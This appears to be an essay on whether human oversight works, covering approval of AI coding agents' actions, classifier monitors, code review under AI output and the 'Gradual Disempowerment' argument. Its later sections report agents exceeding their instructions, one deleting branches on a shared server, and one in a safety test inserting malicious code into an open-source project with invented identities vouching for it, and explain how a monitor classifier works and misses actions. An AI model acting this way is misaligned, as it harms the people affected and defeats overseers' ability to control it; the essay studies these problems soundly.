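| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly decides | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would have to show that the oversight works. Researchers would run lab tests of how laypeople use the tool, then of how practitioners use it. After introducing the system, the agency would continue to monitor its staff, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

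It would also have to publish its justification and obtain democratic approval. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council decides after the department publishes a report and the report is discussed at a public meeting.

This kind of review could catch a faulty general rule, such as Robodebt's averaging, before it affected anyone, but only if the agency's report described the rule. Robodebt's proposal to Cabinet did not describe the averaging. Only monitoring at work could show whether staff who caught errors in the laboratory tests still do so under pressure.

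### Someone to appeal to

Human review can be valuable even when reviewers are poor at detecting errors, because it gives the person affected someone to hear their case. Crick argues that a person's ability to act depends on knowing that AI influenced the decision, understanding enough to challenge it and having somewhere effective to take the challenge. He cites Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several reasons for placing people in automated systems, including to correct errors, justify decisions, be accountable for them and deal with the public.

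An institution's review of an algorithm cannot replace a person who hears an individual's case. A city council might approve a home-care algorithm after excellent tests, but a widower whose spending fell when he stopped seeing his doctor would still need to explain that to someone.

Green doubts that a right to human intervention helps many people. They have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them, they may not know how, and the remedy can be slow. Cigna's expectation that few patients would appeal supports his doubt. But these are reasons not to make appeals the only protection, and Green does not propose leaving algorithms to operate alone.

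An appeal also works only if the reviewer has real authority, and even then it may correct only one case, as the Robodebt tribunal rulings did. For appeals to help people who don't bring one, the agency has to look for a common cause of the errors found on appeal and correct the system that produced them.

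## People approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. An official who reviews a risk score sees one finished output per case, but someone using an agent may have to approve its actions one by one while it works. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a software developer can face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day this way. Most of the evidence on how people handle these decisions comes from software development, and much of it from Anthropic, which sells one of the agents.

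### How a person approves an agent's actions

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning versions of the code that nobody needs any more. With manual approval switched on, the work proceeds in a loop:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a command that lists the branches.
2. The program that runs the model checks the action against its permission rules. Reading a file needs no approval, but changing a file or running most commands does.
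3. If the action needs approval, the program shows it to the developer. She can allow it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about that kind of command.
4. The program runs the approved command and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. A permission prompt would have displayed the command accurately, but to refuse it, the user would have had to notice that it would affect the shared server.

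A second approval often comes later, after the developer submits the finished code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can examine before they become part of the product.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year and found that four asked the user for approval at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, gave users no way to approve or refuse what it did in its remote browser.

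All three conditions for rubber-stamping can arise here. The prompts are numerous, and each refusal delays work that the developer wants to finish and that her employer may be measuring. The agent may also have more information about a command than she does, which leaves her little to go on except its own explanation. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, and said it did not yet have a full answer.

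In one respect the developer has a better reason to check than a welfare official does, because any files the agent wrongly deletes may be her own.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, and 97 per cent according to the August announcement. Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex.

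An approval rate alone does not show how carefully people check an agent's requests, because most requests are harmless. An override rate has the same limitation as a measure of how carefully a clerk checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. If the same share applied to permission prompts, a careful user who refused every irreversible action and nothing else would approve 99.2 per cent of requests.

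Users are much more willing to refuse a plan than a command. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some may prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure how many dangers they notice, but it does suggest that they feel able to contradict the agent. Plans come up less often than commands, and judging them depends more on knowing what one wants than on knowing what a line of code will do.

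An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic's published totals imply the following results.

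| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. Adding a tired person after an automated check may therefore help less than the two separate rates suggest.

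Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the laboratory evidence that people stop looking for rare errors. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the researchers chose the command's position at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

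The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake had no consequences for them, so developers might protect their own projects better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, published these results while announcing that the classifier would become the default. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is low enough that the 97 per cent approval rate probably includes many commands that nobody read.

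### How approval habits change with experience

In the February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving the user's instruction and stopping.

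Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval of each step with active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* argues from the same data that they don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but the agent still completes 91 turns in 100 without interruption. Only about a third of interruptions supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who have switched off approval prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so some interruptions probably replace refusals.

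The comparison has a further weakness, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

People are also less involved in more complex tasks. On the public programming interface, 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

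By June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A developer who does this still has the right to decide, but she has removed herself as the reviewer and never sees the later actions, even to rubber-stamp them.

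### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 pull requests to follow 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

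The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

At least one person reviewed 89 per cent of pull requests before the change and 68 per cent after it, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests the company received before the change. The figures are approximate.

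| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the additional code went through with a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

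These figures do not prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment. They fit the workload condition better than deference to AI. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review, and they received about 9 per cent more comments. If reviewers had been deferring to AI, they should have scrutinised AI-written code less than other code.

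Pressure from the target is harder to isolate. A reviewer who delayed a pull request also lowered a colleague's count, but output barely changed when the officer announced the goal. Output rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. He and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers felt pressure to approve.

The code did not become obviously worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically and had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so results may differ at other firms. It measured success by merged pull requests, which showed managers the faster output but not that people were examining less of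 it.

### What developers have put in place of constant approval

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with a persuasive justification, as it could a human reviewer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

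In an earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The user is best placed to say whether she gave permission, since she knows what she meant. This is a good reason for software to prompt her to clarify the scope of her instructions rather than to approve routine commands.

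Anthropic also reports that serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. It counted only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Users also chose the mode themselves, so riskier work may have been more common in one mode than in the other. The company still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

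Restricting what the agent can do is another option. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Such a limit holds even when nobody is paying attention. But it takes effort to maintain, because each new tool needs its own settings and many useful tasks need network access.

Developers can also reserve human review for consequential actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computations. An agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or to submit a computation. One reason for these limits is that an agent able to edit its own settings could change its own permissions.

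If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 250 actions would need approval for about two, which a person has time to think about. But this depends on the software picking the right two, and the classifier's misses show that it sometimes won't.

Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Hedwig* (2026) presents an experimental coding agent that asks less often if its user usually says yes. A simulated user who approved 95 per cent of requests got fewer check-ins on low-risk work, although the agent still asked when it saw signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files. Asking less often is sensible if the approvals reflect judgment, but if they reflect fatigue, the agent would reduce oversight by the users who were already providing the least. Planting a few requests that the user ought to refuse would help to identify who is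 approving out of fatigue.

### A maintainer who rejected an agent's code

Human review can also stop an agent that is trying to get past it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a cyber test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the models open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

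The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that ten of 122 test runs in late July showed problematic behaviour. In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to vouch for it. Somebody publicly questioned the change, and a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The incident caused no harm.

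The maintainer saw false evidence that other people had already checked the code, which was a reason to defer to them, but still made an independent decision. The maintainer could read the code and had the power to refuse it. The circumstances probably helped too. The change came from a stranger, so the maintainer had no reason to want it, whereas a developer at a permission prompt has asked the agent to do the work. A public challenge had also drawn attention to the change.

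One rejection shows that review can work under these conditions, but it does not show how often. A maintainer with hundreds of contributions waiting, or one whose employer counted how many changes they merged, might have accepted the apparent endorsements.

### Formal authority in "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the concern about approval from single decisions to whole institutions. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary, incremental adoption of AI, without any system seizing power. Citizens might still vote and directors might still sign, but neither would have much effect on what happened. The argument has roughly five steps:

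1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep their cooperation.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, competition pushes organisations to replace people, including those who make decisions.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. People keep their formal rights but find it harder to understand or influence the results.
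4. Losses in one area make others worse. For example, companies that earn their money with few employees could use it to influence the laws that govern them.
5. People eventually lose the practical ability to reverse the process.

The argument is weakest at the fifth step. People who hold formal authority can use it to take back what they have delegated, and they would have strong reasons to do so if institutions began to work against them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about its own version of the argument, saying that delegation does not permanently disempower people while they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly treats an agent's autonomy as something developers can choose, not an inevitable result of its abilities.

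Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition puts anyone who takes authority back at a disadvantage. A company that restored careful human review of every change would ship less than its rivals, and a country that did the same across its economy might fall behind others. This explains why reversal would be difficult, but not why it would become impossible, particularly if governments acted together.

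*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. But a society in which millions were losing their income and influence might not remain stable or willing enough to keep building more capable systems.

The evidence from software development bears mainly on the second and third steps, and it supports the second fairly well. The company in He and colleagues' study kept up with its own output by moving review to software, and users of Claude Code switched off prompts that slowed them down. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, although the most productive developers may have adopted it first. The reported increase gives other firms a reason to follow.

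The evidence for the third step is mixed. Testers who had the right to refuse a dangerous command usually approved it, so their formal authority had little effect on the outcome. But people can approve fewer actions without losing influence. If a classifier blocks a deletion the user never wanted and would have approved by mistake, the result is closer to her wishes than if she had decided herself. She also still chooses the task and rejects many of the agent's plans. Establishing the third step would require evidence that people are losing control over those larger choices as well.

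None of these studies tested whether losses of influence spread from one institution to another. The studies also do not show that such losses are irreversible, since a developer can turn manual approval back on and a company can hire more reviewers. Reversing the losses would become harder if fewer people learned to read code well enough to review it.
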